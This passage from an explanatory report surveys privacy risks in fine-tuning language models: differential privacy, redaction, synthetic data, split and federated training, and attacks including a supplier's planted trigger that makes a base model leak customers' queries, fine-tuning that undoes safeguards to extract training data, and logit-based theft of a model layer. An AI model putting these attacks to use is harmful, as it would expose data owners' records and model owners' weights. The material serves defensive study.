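LoRA protected well against membership inference but barely reduced this leak. Training for longer to undo the supplier's preparation made the leak worse, up to about seven or eight passes, because the model learnt the customer's queries more thoroughly. Customers can also ask a base model for its training data and check whether it responds suspiciously well. This test detected the preparation when the supplier had used a plain-language instruction, but not when the supplier had used a meaningless phrase that no customer would think to try.

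Differentially private training, which adds noise to every update, cut the overlap from 50.9% to about 1% in a test on mathematics problems. It also reduced the model's accuracy on those problems from 14.0% to between 1.2% and 4.6%, depending on the strength of the protection.

The study is a laboratory demonstration and doesn't show that any real supplier has done this. The attack also recovers only the queries, which the attacker has to separate from invented ones. For a bank, though, the queries may be more sensitive than the responses.

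Other researchers have shown different ways for a supplier to cheat. The survey *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) describes altering base weights to make later membership inference easier, an effect that also survives adapter training. *Secret Stealing Attacks on Local LLM Fine-Tuning through Supply-Chain Model Code Backdoors* (2026) covers theft through the program code that often comes with downloaded weights. Customers can read that code before running it, but they can't check a few billion weights in the same way. Choosing a supplier with a reputation to lose is a sensible precaution, but not a technical guarantee.

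### How differentially private training works

The standard way to limit each record's influence is differentially private stochastic gradient descent (DP-SGD), which changes ordinary training in a few places:

1. The software picks a random batch, giving every example in the dataset the same small chance of selection.
2. It computes a separate gradient for each example instead of one for the whole batch.
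3. It clips each gradient. If the gradient is longer than a fixed limit C, the software shrinks it to length C.
4. It averages the clipped gradients.
5. It adds random noise to the average and uses the result to update the weights.

For a batch of B examples with gradients g₁ to g_B, the update is based on

(1/B) × [clip(g₁) + … + clip(g_B)] + noise, where the noise has standard deviation σC/B

Clipping ensures that even a very unusual record can move the average by at most C/B. The noise is of a similar size, so an observer can't tell whether a small shift came from that record or from chance. The setting σ controls how large the noise is relative to that maximum. Every update reveals a little more about the data, so the engineers have to fix the number of updates in advance and choose σ to match. Google's software for DP-SGD stops with an error if someone tries to train beyond that number.

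Clipping without noise barely reduces accuracy, but it doesn't reliably prevent secrets from being extracted. When Noor and colleagues tried it, the share of secrets repeated ten times that Gemma-2-2B leaked fell from 88.1% to 40.8%. However, Llama-3.2-1B still leaked every secret that appeared fifty times, and Gemma-3-1B leaked more of these than it had without clipping. When they also added noise, at ε = 5, none of the four models leaked any secrets in 9,600 attempts.

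### What ε promises

Take two datasets, D and D′, that differ in one record. A training procedure M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible finished models,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

Under differential privacy, training is almost as likely to produce any given model without a particular record as with it. The parameter ε sets how close the two probabilities must be, and δ allows a small chance that this guarantee fails. Engineers usually set δ below one divided by the number of records, because a larger value would permit a procedure that publishes one randomly chosen record in full.

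Differential privacy limits how sure an attacker can become that a particular document was in the dataset. If δ is close to zero and the attacker starts with even odds, seeing the model can multiply those odds by at most e^ε. With ε = 1, the odds become at most 2.72 to 1, so the attacker can be at most 73% sure. With ε = 2, the limit is 88%. With ε = 8, the odds can reach 2,981 to 1, or 99.97%, so the formal guarantee offers almost no protection.

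How confident an attacker can become also depends on their initial estimate. With ε = 1, an attacker who starts out thinking there is a 1% chance that the letter was in the dataset can raise that estimate to at most 2.7%.

Measured leaks are usually far below these limits. At ε = 3, 5 and 8, Noor and colleagues extracted nothing, and their membership attack did no better than guessing. The guarantee covers the worst case, including an attacker who knows every record but one and sees every update during training. A real attacker usually sees only the finished model.

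Stronger attacks can still reveal something about the training data. Marek and colleagues trained a second model on similar data for comparison and scored their attack on the scale where 0.5 is guessing. Without differential privacy, the attack scored close to 1. At ε = 8, it averaged 0.73 on text unlike the base model's original training data and 0.78 on text that resembled it, while a weaker attack on the same models scored between 0.51 and 0.55. A bank whose fraud reports read like ordinary business emails may therefore be slightly more exposed than one whose records use an unusual internal format.

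At ε = 0.1, the stronger attack still averaged 0.61 and 0.64, above the maximum of about 0.53 that the definition allows on this scale. Some of the measured leak probably comes from how the test was set up.

Vendors sometimes advertise differential privacy without giving ε. A customer should ask for the figure, and also what counts as one record.

### How much accuracy it costs

The loss varies enormously between experiments. Google DeepMind's *Tutorial of DP-SGD LoRA fine-tuning Gemma3 in Keras on SAMSum dataset* (2025) tunes Gemma 3 4B to summarise chat conversations, using 14,732 examples. Its main score, ROUGE-1, measures how many words a summary shares with one written by a person. The untuned model scores 0.341, ordinary fine-tuning raises this to 0.512, and private fine-tuning at ε = 4 reaches 0.487. Differential privacy therefore keeps about 85% of the improvement. The other results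 are much worse:

| Experiment | Task | ε | Batch size | Without DP | With DP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind, Gemma 3 4B | Summarising chats (ROUGE-1) | 4 | 1,024 | 0.512 | 0.487 |
| Noor and colleagues, Gemma-2-2B | Whether one sentence follows from another | 5 | 64 | 86.5% | 73.8% |
| Noor and colleagues, Llama-3.2-1B | Whether one sentence follows from another | 5 | 64 | 78.8% | 47.4% |
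| Zhang and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B | Mathematics problems | 8 | 48 | 14.0% | 2.2% |

The task in the middle rows has three possible answers, so guessing would score about 33%.

Batch size probably explains much of this. The noise in the average is σC/B, so at the same σ a batch of 1,024 has about a twentieth of the noise of a batch of 48. Google DeepMind also used a learning rate 300 times higher than the other two studies did. Noor and colleagues deliberately kept their settings the same with and without privacy, which makes the comparison clean but doesn't produce the best private model. Their figures and Zhang and colleagues' probably overstate what a well-tuned private job would lose. Their privacy results may also slightly overstate how well the method protects the training data, because a model that has learnt less of everything has less to reveal.

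Models also adapt more easily to summarising chats than to mathematics. An organisation with a few hundred examples can't form large random batches, and differential privacy may lower its model's performance by more than fine-tuning raises it.

Private training also needs more memory and time, about 1.5 times as much as ordinary training in Zhang and colleagues' test, because the software has to handle each example's gradient separately.

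Google has gone furthest in applying differential privacy at scale, using it throughout the original training of VaultGemma, a model with a billion weights. *VaultGemma* (2025) reports a guarantee of ε ≤ 2, with batches of about 518,000 sequences of text. On HellaSwag, a test of common-sense sentence completion, the model scores 39.1, against 61.0 for the ordinary Gemma 3 of the same size. On TriviaQA, a test of factual knowledge, it scores 11.2 against 39.8. Google compares its performance to that of non-private models from about five years earlier.

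VaultGemma protects the data that Google trained it on, but not the data a customer later uses to fine-tune it. Noor and colleagues tested it as one of four models and, after ordinary fine-tuning, recovered 45.8% of the secrets that appeared fifty times. Likewise, privately fine-tuning an ordinary base model does not protect the model owner's original training data.

Google's fine-tuning tools are therefore more relevant to customers than VaultGemma itself. According to *JAX-Privacy* (2026), a paper on Google's free software library, the company has used the library internally to tune models with several billion weights on thousands of machines. In a June 2026 conference talk, *Private Tuning of LLMs in Practice*, Sinha, McKenna and colleagues presented a workflow for companies that want to tune Gemma on their own data.

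### Protecting one example and protecting one person

The definition above protects a single record, which in most fine-tuning jobs is one training example. But a patient may have ten letters in the dataset, and a bank's client may have thousands of transactions. The guarantee for each person weakens with every additional record. If ε = 1 for each letter, then ε = 10 for the ten letters together, which puts practically no limit on how well an attacker can tell whether the patient was in the dataset.

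VaultGemma's privacy guarantee covers one sequence of 1,024 tokens and treats repeated sequences as separate records. Google tested about a million samples of training text and detected no memorisation. In *Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model*, Diwan, Wang and Alabi then tested passages that appear at least five times in the Pile, a large public collection of text. Given the first half of each passage, VaultGemma completed 7.6% of them exactly, compared with 10.9% for the ordinary Gemma-2-2B. With five attempts per passage, VaultGemma's figure rose to 9.8%.

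Both findings are consistent with the guarantee, which does not cover text that appears in many documents. Diwan and colleagues could not check which passages were in Google's training data, but the comparison with Gemma-2-2B suggests that differential privacy protects repeated text much less than Google's test implied.

To protect all of a person's examples rather than each one separately, the software has to limit that person's total influence on the model. It can cap the number of examples each person contributes and add enough noise to cover all of them. Or it can compute one combined update per person, clip that update and then add noise. Google Research's *Fine-tuning LLMs with user-level differential privacy* recommends a strategy that resembles federated learning, in which each person's device computes its own update. Protecting a person takes more noise than protecting a single example,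 and the researchers note that even small reductions in noise can improve quality significantly.

Hiding any one contributor's data works best when many people each contribute a little. A law firm with twelve large clients can't hide any one of them without discarding most of what the model would learn from that client. Such a firm would probably do better to train a separate adapter for each client and let only staff on that client's cases use it.

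Differential privacy also doesn't hide patterns that the records share. If a lender's dataset follows one secret rule for refusing loans, removing a single record leaves the rule in place, so a model trained with differential privacy can still learn it. Learning such patterns is usually the purpose of fine-tuning, so the lender has to protect the rule by controlling who can query the model.

### Redaction, synthetic data and leaving out the queries

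Removing names, phone numbers and account numbers before training takes little effort, and the removed details can't be recovered from the model. Automatic filters work well on standard formats but miss some sensitive information. *Secret Stealing Attacks on Local LLM Fine-Tuning* cites two official investigations. In 2024 South Korea's privacy regulator found national identity numbers and credit-card numbers in the training data of six AI companies. In 2026 Canadian regulators found sensitive information in conversations that OpenAI had used to fine-tune GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, despite filtering and human review.

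Redaction also leaves in details that can identify a person. A discharge letter without a name can still describe a rare disease, a small town and an unusual accident, which may be enough for a neighbour to recognise the patient. Redaction does little for trade secrets, because the content itself is sensitive. It is still worth doing before any fine-tuning job, because it reduces the damage from every other failure, including a host that reads the file.

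To make synthetic data, the data owner tunes a model on the real records and has it write artificial ones, which the owner then shares or trains on. Mitchell and colleagues tested how much of the original data leaks through this process. They tuned Gemma 3 12B on emails from the energy company Enron, with canaries repeated ten times, and had it write 100,000 new emails. They then trained a second model on only the new emails and attacked it. The second model had picked up faint traces of the canaries spread across the whole collection, and the researchers could recover the endings of a significant number of them, though the model had never seen them directly.

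The synthetic emails leaked considerably less than the tuned model itself, but the experiment is still good evidence against treating generated text as anonymous. A data owner that wants a guarantee can tune the generating model with differential privacy, and the guarantee then covers everything the model generates. If the owner generates the synthetic records on its own machines, it can send them to an outside host without sharing the real ones.

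Leaving the queries out of the loss is the easiest measure to apply, usually through a single setting in the training software. It reduced the dishonest supplier's overlap score from 29.8% to 5.2%, lower than the 13.4% for an honest base model with the queries included. Any customer that only needs the model to produce answers should probably do this.

This setting protects only the queries, though. If a hospital trains a model to summarise letters, the letter is the query and the summary is the answer, so the model still learns every summary. The setting would not have kept out the phone numbers and email addresses planted in Noor and colleagues' experiment, because those were themselves the answers. It also doesn't help when the same details appear in both the query and the answer, as a patient's diagnosis almost certainly would.

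### Why hiding the job doesn't help

All of these leaks can happen even if nobody observes the training. A hospital that tunes a model inside a trusted execution environment (TEE) gets the same weights as on an ordinary machine. If those weights have memorised a patient's phone number, the model will complete it for anyone allowed to query it, and a dishonest supplier's secret instruction will work as well as it would have without the TEE.

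DP-SGD does not hide the letters from a host that runs it on an ordinary machine, because the host reads each one in full before the software adds any noise.

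## Can the owner's model be copied or exposed through fine-tuning?

A company that lets outsiders fine-tune its closed model needs to keep the weights, the model's design and sometimes the text it was first trained on secret. Anyone who can read the weights can copy the model exactly. Someone who can only send requests through an interface learns far less, because they have to infer it from the answers.

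### Copying the weights from a machine

When a vendor installs a closed model in a customer's building, the customer's administrators can normally read the weights, the number and size of the layers, and the training code. GPT-3's 350 gigabytes of weights would fit on a portable drive. An administrator who copies the weights once will still have them after the contract ends.

The French company Mistral had a leak of this kind in January 2024, when a model called Miqu appeared online. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed that an employee of an early customer had leaked a compressed version of one of the company's older models.

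A vendor can reduce this risk by encrypting the weights before delivery and controlling who gets the key. Red Hat's *Enhancing AI inference security with confidential computing* (2025) describes a design in which the vendor packs the weights into an encrypted container image, the usual package for cloud software. The vendor releases the key only after remote attestation shows that the receiving machine is a genuine trusted execution environment (TEE) running approved software. The check matters because administrators of an ordinary machine could copy the decrypted weights from memory. At the time, Red Hat was still developing the design with an open-source community and did not offer it as a supported product.

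Pattern Labs and Anthropic compare three places where the vendor can keep the key. The cloud company's own key service is the most convenient, but an intruder who takes over the vendor's administrator account could find the encrypted weights, edit the access rules and decrypt them. A key service on the vendor's own machine avoids this weakness, but the vendor has to build it securely and connect to it over an outside network. A key service inside the TEE keeps the key from ever leaving the TEE, but it is hard to build if the TEE has no permanent storage. For especially risky models, the vendor can keep the key service offline except when loading the weights.

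Encrypting the copy delivered to the customer doesn't protect other copies. Vendors usually finish training a model outside a TEE, so a readable version exists on their own systems, and an old backup may be easier to steal than the customer's copy.

A program that only runs a finished model never has to output weights, so its designers can block everything except text, but a fine-tuning program has to save its results and often saves intermediate versions too. If it writes merged weights to a disk that the customer can read, the customer gets a working copy of the secret model, however well the TEE protected the job. The program should release only the adapter, or encrypt the merged weights with a key that the customer can't use outside the TEE.

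### Getting a model to reveal its original training data

An ordinary interface only lets a customer send prompts, but a fine-tuning interface also lets them change the model's behaviour and then prompt the changed version. Many of a model's safeguards are learned behaviour that more training can undo. For example, a chat model rarely recites its training data, partly because its makers trained it to hold conversations and refuse certain requests.

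Researchers first got training data out of ChatGPT with a prompt alone. In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023) asked it to repeat one word forever. After a while, it sometimes stopped repeating the word and produced unrelated text, some of it copied from its training data. They recovered more than 10,000 training examples with $200 of requests. They reported the problem to OpenAI in August 2023, and this particular prompt no longer works.

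In a follow-up study, *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from Aligned, Production Language Models*, Nasr, Rando and colleagues (2025) used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to train a chat model on 1,000 texts. The first few tokens of each text were the prompt, and the whole text was the desired answer. This taught the model to continue whatever text it received, as models do before they are trained as chatbots. The researchers then prompted it with random five-token snippets from Wikipedia. They counted an answer as memorised if it contained at least 50 consecutive tokens that also appeared in a nine-terabyte collection of public text, but not in the fine-tuning data.

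| Share of answers with memorised text | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 0.29% | 0.97% |
| After tuning on 1,000 ordinary documents | 10.23% | 11.49% |
| After tuning on 1,000 texts already extracted from ChatGPT | 23.73% | 20.46% |

The fine-tuning cost $3 for GPT-3.5 and $30 for GPT-4. An attacker could also target a particular document by supplying its beginning. Given excerpts from published books, the fine-tuned GPT-3.5 reproduced the next 50 tokens exactly about 4% of the time.

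These figures are minimums, because the researchers could recognise memorised text only if it was in their own collection. But that collection came from the public web, where popular passages appear many times, and repetition makes memorisation more likely. The experiment is therefore weak evidence of how easily someone could extract a rare document that the model's owner had licensed privately.

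Nasr and colleagues expected that, without significant changes to fine-tuning services, this attack would be harder to fix than the repeated-word prompt, and later work supports this. In *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) used the fine-tuning interfaces of GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro to teach the models to expand plot summaries into full passages. In one experiment, they trained the models only on Haruki Murakami's novels and tested them on books by 32 other authors. Before fine-tuning, GPT-4o had never reproduced more than 26 consecutive words. Afterwards, verbatim passages of more than 50 words covered 68.9% of the children's novel *Coraline*.

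The study's headline figure is that the models reproduced up to 85–90% of some books, but it counts matches as short as five words and combines 100 attempts for each passage. In the tests on other authors, about 77% of the matching words were in runs of five to nine words, which are much weaker evidence of copying than the long runs.

Screening the training file would probably not stop this attack, because training on Virginia Woolf's novels, which are out of copyright, worked about as well as training on Murakami's. Artificial stories had little effect, probably because the models had never seen them in their original training. Checking the model's answers helps more. Gemini often returned an empty response when Google's filter detected a passage from a book, and a model owner could use a similar filter for its own confidential documents.

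A model can still expose its training data after its owner closes the fine-tuning service. *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) reports recovering long parts of books from four commercial models without fine-tuning them.

### Recovering one layer through an interface

An interface can also reveal information about the weights themselves. In its last step, a language model turns a list of h numbers, called the hidden state, into a score for each of the l tokens it knows:

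scores = E × hidden state

E is a weight matrix with l rows and h columns. In one version of Meta's original LLaMA, l is 32,000 and h is 4,096, so only 4,096 numbers determine all 32,000 scores.

This leaves a pattern in the answers. Suppose a tiny model has three tokens and a hidden state of two numbers. Each answer is then a point in three-dimensional space, but all the points lie on one plane. Someone who collects enough answers will notice the plane and conclude that h is 2. For a real model, the attacker collects more than h lists of scores and counts the independent directions they cover, which gives h. Those directions also give E, apart from an unknown h-by-h matrix that mixes its columns.

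In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) extracted part of OpenAI's models with the company's permission. The interface showed probabilities for only the five most likely tokens, but users could raise any token's score. By raising a few tokens at a time into the top five, the researchers could work out all the scores.

For a small model called ada, finding the hidden dimension, h, cost $1 and recovering the final layer cost $4. For two versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, finding h cost $200 and $800. The researchers estimated that recovering the full layer would cost $2,000 and $8,000, but didn't extract it. OpenAI confirmed their values of h and asked them not to publish the ones for GPT-3.5 Turbo. Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024) independently estimated that model's h at about 4,096, for under $1,000, in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary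 Information*.

The stolen layer is only about 2% of a 7-billion-weight model in the LLaMA example, where E has 32,000 × 4,096, or about 131 million, weights. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to reach the layers before it, because those layers don't combine as simply, and no immediate practical use for the stolen layer. Their result matters mainly because it was the first attack to extract precise information about the inside of a commercial language model through its interface.

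In response, OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces to block the attack or make it more expensive. One fix the researchers had suggested, forbidding users from adjusting scores and viewing probabilities in the same request, would make the attack about ten times more expensive.

According to *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (2025), users of OpenAI's interface could still adjust scores and see the most likely token's probability, which was enough to work out other tokens' probabilities through repeated requests. *Beyond Indistinguishability* (2026) finds that interfaces typically show probabilities for at most 20 tokens. *Can Watermarking Techniques Help Prevent LLM Model Stealing?* (2026) proposes slightly altering the scores so that an attacker can't find h. Such noise can also make the answers less useful, as Carlini and colleagues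 had warned.

### Recovering the base model from several tuned versions

A model owner might assume that a customer who receives only a tuned model can't get back to the original. Horwitz, Kahana and Hoshen (2024), in *Recovering the Pre-Fine-Tuning Weights of Generative Models*, showed that this can be wrong when the owner has tuned several versions with LoRA and merged each adapter into the weights. Every version then contains the same base matrix W plus a different small update:

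W₁ = W + B₁A₁, W₂ = W + B₂A₂, W₃ = W + B₃A₃, and so on

Subtracting one version from another removes W and leaves only the difference between their adapters. This difference has rank at most 2r, so it is far simpler than an arbitrary matrix of the same size.

A small example shows why recovering the original weights takes several fine-tuned versions. Suppose a matrix has three rows, and the first adapter changes only the first row, the second only the second row and the third only the third. Someone with the first two versions sees two different first rows and can't tell which is the original. The third version's first row matches the second's, so that row is the original. Real adapters change the whole matrix, but only along a few directions, so the same comparison can be made between directions instead of rows.

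The researchers' software first averages all the versions to get an initial guess at W. It subtracts this guess from each version and identifies the part of the difference that a low-rank adapter could have produced. It then removes that part from each version, averages the results to get a new guess, and repeats the process until the guess barely changes.

The attack recovered two image models almost exactly, using five fine-tuned versions of each. For the language model Mistral-7B, the researchers used 12 versions after ordinary fine-tuning and eight after training on human preferences. The attack needs no training data and doesn't require running the model. A cluster of desktop graphics cards could recover Mistral-7B in under five minutes. The researchers knew of no defence.

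The attack works only if the attacker has the full merged weights of several versions, all tuned with LoRA from the same base model. Access through an interface isn't enough, and neither are the adapters alone, since they don't contain the original weights W. The attack also doesn't cover full fine-tuning, where the changes need not be low-rank. Many merged LoRA models are available online, but most come from open-weight models whose originals anyone can download. In 2024 the researchers knew of no major family of models whose makers had used LoRA for safety training and released several versions.

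In confidential fine-tuning, the conditions could arise if a vendor gave readable merged models to several customers who then compared them, or gave one customer a separate version for each of a dozen departments. Any of these customers would already have a working copy of the secret model, so the vendor's main mistake would be handing over readable merged weights at all. But recovering W would also harm the other customers, because subtracting it from each version leaves that version's adapter update, which may reveal something about the data used to train it.

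### Copying behaviour through distillation

Distillation means training one model on another model's answers. The new model learns to imitate the original, but its weights are different and its design may be too. Encrypting the weights doesn't prevent this, because users still need to see the original model's answers.

In September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms...* (2026). Distillation is common and not itself illegal, though OpenAI and Anthropic restrict using it to build competing models. Reuters reported in November that one American official considered distillation the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap with American ones, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called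 it one of several factors.

### Who controls the adapter, and what it reveals

An adapter depends on both the data owner's records and the model owner's weights, so the contract should settle who owns it, who may hold a copy and who must delete it. Exclusive use of an adapter doesn't always include the right to export it, as with the tuned models that Microsoft serves through an interface. A customer that runs its own code on rented machines with an open-weight model can export the adapter file.

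The owner of a closed model has a reason to refuse to export adapters, even though an adapter won't run without the base model. The dimensions of B and A reveal the exact size of every adapted matrix, and the file usually shows the number of layers too. A customer who opens the file could learn more about the model's design than Carlini and colleagues learnt about the design of GPT-3.5 Turbo for several hundred dollars.

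The data owner should also be careful with the adapter file, because it can reveal something about the training data even without the base model. *W2T* (2026) describes training a simple classifier on adapter weights alone to predict properties of the data, such as facial features in a set of celebrity photographs or the emotions in a set of texts. The weights also indicated how well each adapter would perform. *Dataset Size Recovery from LoRA Weights* (2024) describes using an image generator's adapter weights to work out how many examples the owner had used.

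Access to the base model makes it easier to infer what data a model was fine-tuned on. *Embedding-Space Fingerprinting of LoRA Fine-Tunes* (2026) reports that a classifier could identify the subject area of the training data, even for datasets it had never seen. It worked better with the tuned model's activations and answers than with the adapter's weights alone. For a law firm or a drug company, the subject area itself may be confidential.

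None of these studies recovered whole documents from an adapter by itself, but an adapter has room for a lot of text. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) found that a model could store 3.95 bits of random text per weight under full fine-tuning. At that rate, an adapter with 10 million weights could hold about 5 megabytes, or roughly ten novels. The rate for adapters may differ, and real training isn't designed to fill them, so this is only a rough estimate of the worst case.

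Anyone with both the adapter and the base model can run the tuned model and try to extract its training data. If the base model is open-weight, anyone who obtains the adapter can do this. If the base model is closed, its owner still can, so a data owner that wants to keep its records from the model owner must also withhold the adapter.

An owner can also watermark an adapter to help trace unauthorised copies. *LoRAGuard* (2025) describes training the adapter to give particular answers to secret inputs, which the owner can send to a model suspected of using it. The method is designed to work whether someone adds the adapter to a base model or subtracts it, as people sometimes do to remove a behaviour. A watermark may help the owner prove misuse, but it doesn't stop anyone from copying the file or studying its contents.

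## Can the work be divided or encrypted so that neither side hands over its secret?

A data owner and a model owner can train a model together without either handing over everything. They can divide the model, with each side running part of it, or they can encrypt the numbers and compute on them without decrypting them. Dividing the model is fast, but each side still reveals something to the other. Encryption protects much more, but so far it is too slow for anything except very small jobs.

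### Training against a weaker copy

In offsite-tuning, the data owner trains on its own machines with a weakened copy of the secret model. Xiao, Lin and Han (2023), in *Offsite-Tuning*, give the example of a hospital that can't share patient records with the model's owner. The method has four steps:

1. The model owner removes many of the model's middle layers. The remaining middle layers form the stand-in.
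2. It sends the data owner the stand-in, together with the model's real first two and last two layers.
3. The data owner trains only these four outer layers on its records and leaves the stand-in unchanged.
4. The data owner sends the outer layers back, and the model owner puts them around the complete middle.

The stand-in behaves roughly like the full set of middle layers, so gradients passed through it update the outer layers in roughly the right direction. Xiao and colleagues call the outer layers an adapter, but unlike a LoRA adapter, they are part of the original model.

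The stand-in has to be good enough to guide the training, but not so good that the data owner no longer needs the full model. Xiao and colleagues tested this on GPT2-XL, a 48-layer OpenAI model from 2019. They cut the 44 middle layers to 16, then trained those 16 to imitate the original 44. Frikha and colleagues later compared the result with their own ordinary fine-tuning of the same model. The table gives the accuracy on WebQuestions (factual questions) and SciQ (multiple-choice science questions).

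| GPT2-XL | WebQuestions | SciQ |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 1.5% | 83.2% |
| Tuned stand-in on its own | 18.9% | 92.7% |
| Full model with the returned layers | 19.9% | 93.2% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning (Xiao and colleagues) | 26.4% | 92.5% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning (Frikha and colleagues) | 32.4% | 93.5% |

Offsite-tuning barely lowers the score on SciQ. On WebQuestions, it scores 12.5 points below Frikha and colleagues' baseline, but only 6.5 below Xiao and colleagues' own. Part of the larger gap therefore comes from differences in how the two teams trained their baselines.

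The tuned stand-in scores only one point lower than the full model on WebQuestions and half a point lower on SciQ. This is a bigger problem for the model owner, because a data owner with these tasks could keep the stand-in and stop paying for the original.

The gap was much wider for OPT-6.7B, a Meta model, where the tuned stand-in scored 8.0% on WebQuestions and the full model 23.9%. Here the researchers had only removed layers, without training the rest to make up for the loss. The data owner therefore received 22 of the model's 32 layers unchanged, so the stand-in still contained most of the secret even though it performed badly.

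Xiao and colleagues acknowledge they have not shown that the method leaks nothing. They suggest that others investigate whether someone could reconstruct the full model from the stand-in, or the records from the trained layers. The second risk is familiar, since the model owner ends up with a complete tuned model and can try to extract memorised text from it. *Navigating the Designs of Privacy-Preserving Fine-tuning for Large Language Models* (2025) points out that the data owner also has to send its later queries to the model owner. For example, a hospital that kept its letters in-house during training would have to send new letters to the model owner whenever it used the model on them.

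Offsite-tuning with LoRA applied to the outer layers trained GPT2-XL 6.5 times as fast as full fine-tuning and needed 7 gigabytes of memory instead of 40.

Later versions mostly try to build a better stand-in. *GradOT* (Yao, Tan and colleagues, 2025) estimates how removing each part of the middle layers would affect the gradients that reach the outer layers and the stand-in's own error. It then compresses the layers to preserve the gradients but increase the error. On LLaMA-7B, the full model with the returned layers averaged 58.2% across eight question-answering tests, compared with 54.1% for offsite-tuning with simple layer removal. On the smaller OPT-1.3B, it averaged 49.8%, nearly the same as full fine-tuning (49.9%), while the tuned stand-in averaged 45.0%.

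This nearly removes the loss of accuracy, but the protection for the model is still weak. Yao and colleagues measure privacy by how much worse the stand-in performs than the full model. For the 7-billion-parameter models, their stand-in keeps about 70% of the parameters, and a competitor could learn a lot from those however poorly the stand-in performs.

### Splitting the model between two machines

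Split fine-tuning keeps the middle layers on the model owner's machines. In the usual version, which *From Prompts to Responses* (2026) calls "head-body-tail", the data owner runs the first few layers and the last few. The data owner puts a batch of text through the first layers and sends the resulting activations to the model owner, who runs the middle layers and sends back their output. The data owner then runs the last layers and compares the prediction with the right answer. The gradients travel the same route in reverse.

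The traffic is manageable. If each token's activations are 4,096 numbers of two bytes each, a 500-token letter requires sending about 4 megabytes between the two sides four times in each training step. Splitting the work doesn't change the calculation, so the tuned model should be as good as one tuned without splitting.

The model owner can often work out the text without ever receiving it. *What Does the Server See?* (2026) describes an attack that needs only the activations the model owner already receives. The attacker guesses the numbers that represent the text and runs them through its own copy of the first layers. It then compares the result with the activations it received and keeps adjusting the guess until the two match.

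This can succeed because, as an earlier mathematical result showed, different texts almost always produce different activations. If the attacker's guess gives exactly the same activations as the hidden text, the guess is right. The search may stop before it reaches an exact match, but the activations are still closer to an unusual encoding of the letter than to a summary of it.

*Stealing Training Data from Large Language Models in Decentralized Training* (2025) tested a related attack on fine-tuning data for the case where several participants each run some of the model's layers. With GPT2-XL, the recovered text scored between 0.84 and 0.98 across four datasets on ROUGE-1, which measures word overlap with the original text on a scale from 0 to 1. The attack recovered most of the words even on the dataset with the lowest score, which contained personal information.

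A data owner that tunes its own layers and keeps the new versions secret gets little protection from this attack. *Privacy-Preserving Split Learning for Federated LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) explains that fine-tuning changes the weights so little that the model owner's copy of the original layers is still accurate enough for the attack. The answers are exposed in the same way, because the model owner can put the output of the middle layers through its own copy of the last layers and see what they predict.

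For some data owners, the most sensitive part of the training data is the labels, the answers the model learns to give, such as verdicts of fraud. *Label Privacy in Split Learning for Large Models with Parameter-Efficient Training* (Zmushko, Mansurov and colleagues, 2024) treats hiding these labels from the company that runs the model as a separate problem.

Gradients make the attacks stronger. Training pushes the model towards the correct next token, so the gradient at one position gives a clue about the token that follows it. The attacker in *LLM-Attack Suite* (2026) makes two lists of likely tokens for each position, one from the activations and one from the gradients, then looks for the sequence whose activations best match the real ones. *A Survey on Split Learning for LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that BiSR, an earlier attack of this type, reconstructed private text significantly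 more accurately than attacks that used only activations or only gradients.

The model owner exposes part of its model too, because the data owner needs the real first and last layers. The data owner can also feed any activations it chooses into the middle layers and record the outputs, which are useful for training an imitation.

### Sharing updates instead of records

Federated fine-tuning lets several data owners train one model together. Suppose five hospitals each have too few letters to tune a good model alone. Each downloads the same base model, trains an adapter on its own letters and sends only the changes to a coordinator. The coordinator averages the five sets of changes and sends the result back for the next round.

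The letters never leave the hospitals, so no central collection exists for an intruder to steal. But the changes can reveal what a hospital trained on. Take a layer with three inputs and two outputs, and suppose that the input for one token is (2, 5, 1). If the errors at the two outputs are 3 and −1, the gradient for the layer's weights is each error multiplied by the input:

(6, 15, 3) and (−2, −5, −1)

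Both rows are multiples of (2, 5, 1), so anyone who receives the gradient can work out the input except for its scale. They can then look for the token whose representation matches. Averaging over a large batch makes this harder because it mixes many inputs.

LoRA also makes it harder to recover training text, because the participants share gradients for far fewer weights. The adapter's matrix A has only r rows, where r is the adapter's rank, so its gradient can separate at most r inputs. *Breaking the Privacy Promise* (2026) notes that an attack called DAGER therefore works only if the number of tokens is no greater than r. A rank of 16 would limit the attack to about one sentence.

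A dishonest coordinator can get around this limit. *MineGrad* (Sami, Sen and Güler, 2026) describes an attack in which the coordinator alters the base model and the adapter before sending them out, so that the gradients preserve the participants' data in a form it can decode. The attack recovered text and images with high accuracy, and it works even when the number of tokens exceeds the rank. Hospitals could make this attack harder by downloading a well-known open-weight model directly from its publisher, because the coordinator could then no longer alter the base model.

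The risk is less clear when the coordinator is honest and only looks at what it receives. Older attacks often fail on realistic jobs, but *TIGER* (2026) warns that these failures may understate the danger, because those attacks were slow or sensitive to small numerical errors. Participants can also use secure aggregation, in which each one adds random numbers to its changes. The random numbers cancel out when the changes are added together, so the coordinator learns only the sum. This hides each hospital's contribution, but not what the finished model has memorised.

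Federated fine-tuning can't keep a closed model secret, because every participant needs a full copy. In *FedProxy*, Fan, Ma and colleagues (2026) try to solve this by borrowing the stand-in from offsite-tuning. The model owner removes half the layers and sends the rest to the participants, who train adapters for all the layers they receive instead of only the outer ones. The owner merges their changes and copies the trained layers back into the full model.

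With Llama 2 7B and four participants, the tuned full model averaged 69.9% on question-answering and language-understanding tests. Ordinary fine-tuning with all the data in one place reached 77.2%. A federated version of offsite-tuning reached 53.0%, barely above the untuned model's 50.5%.

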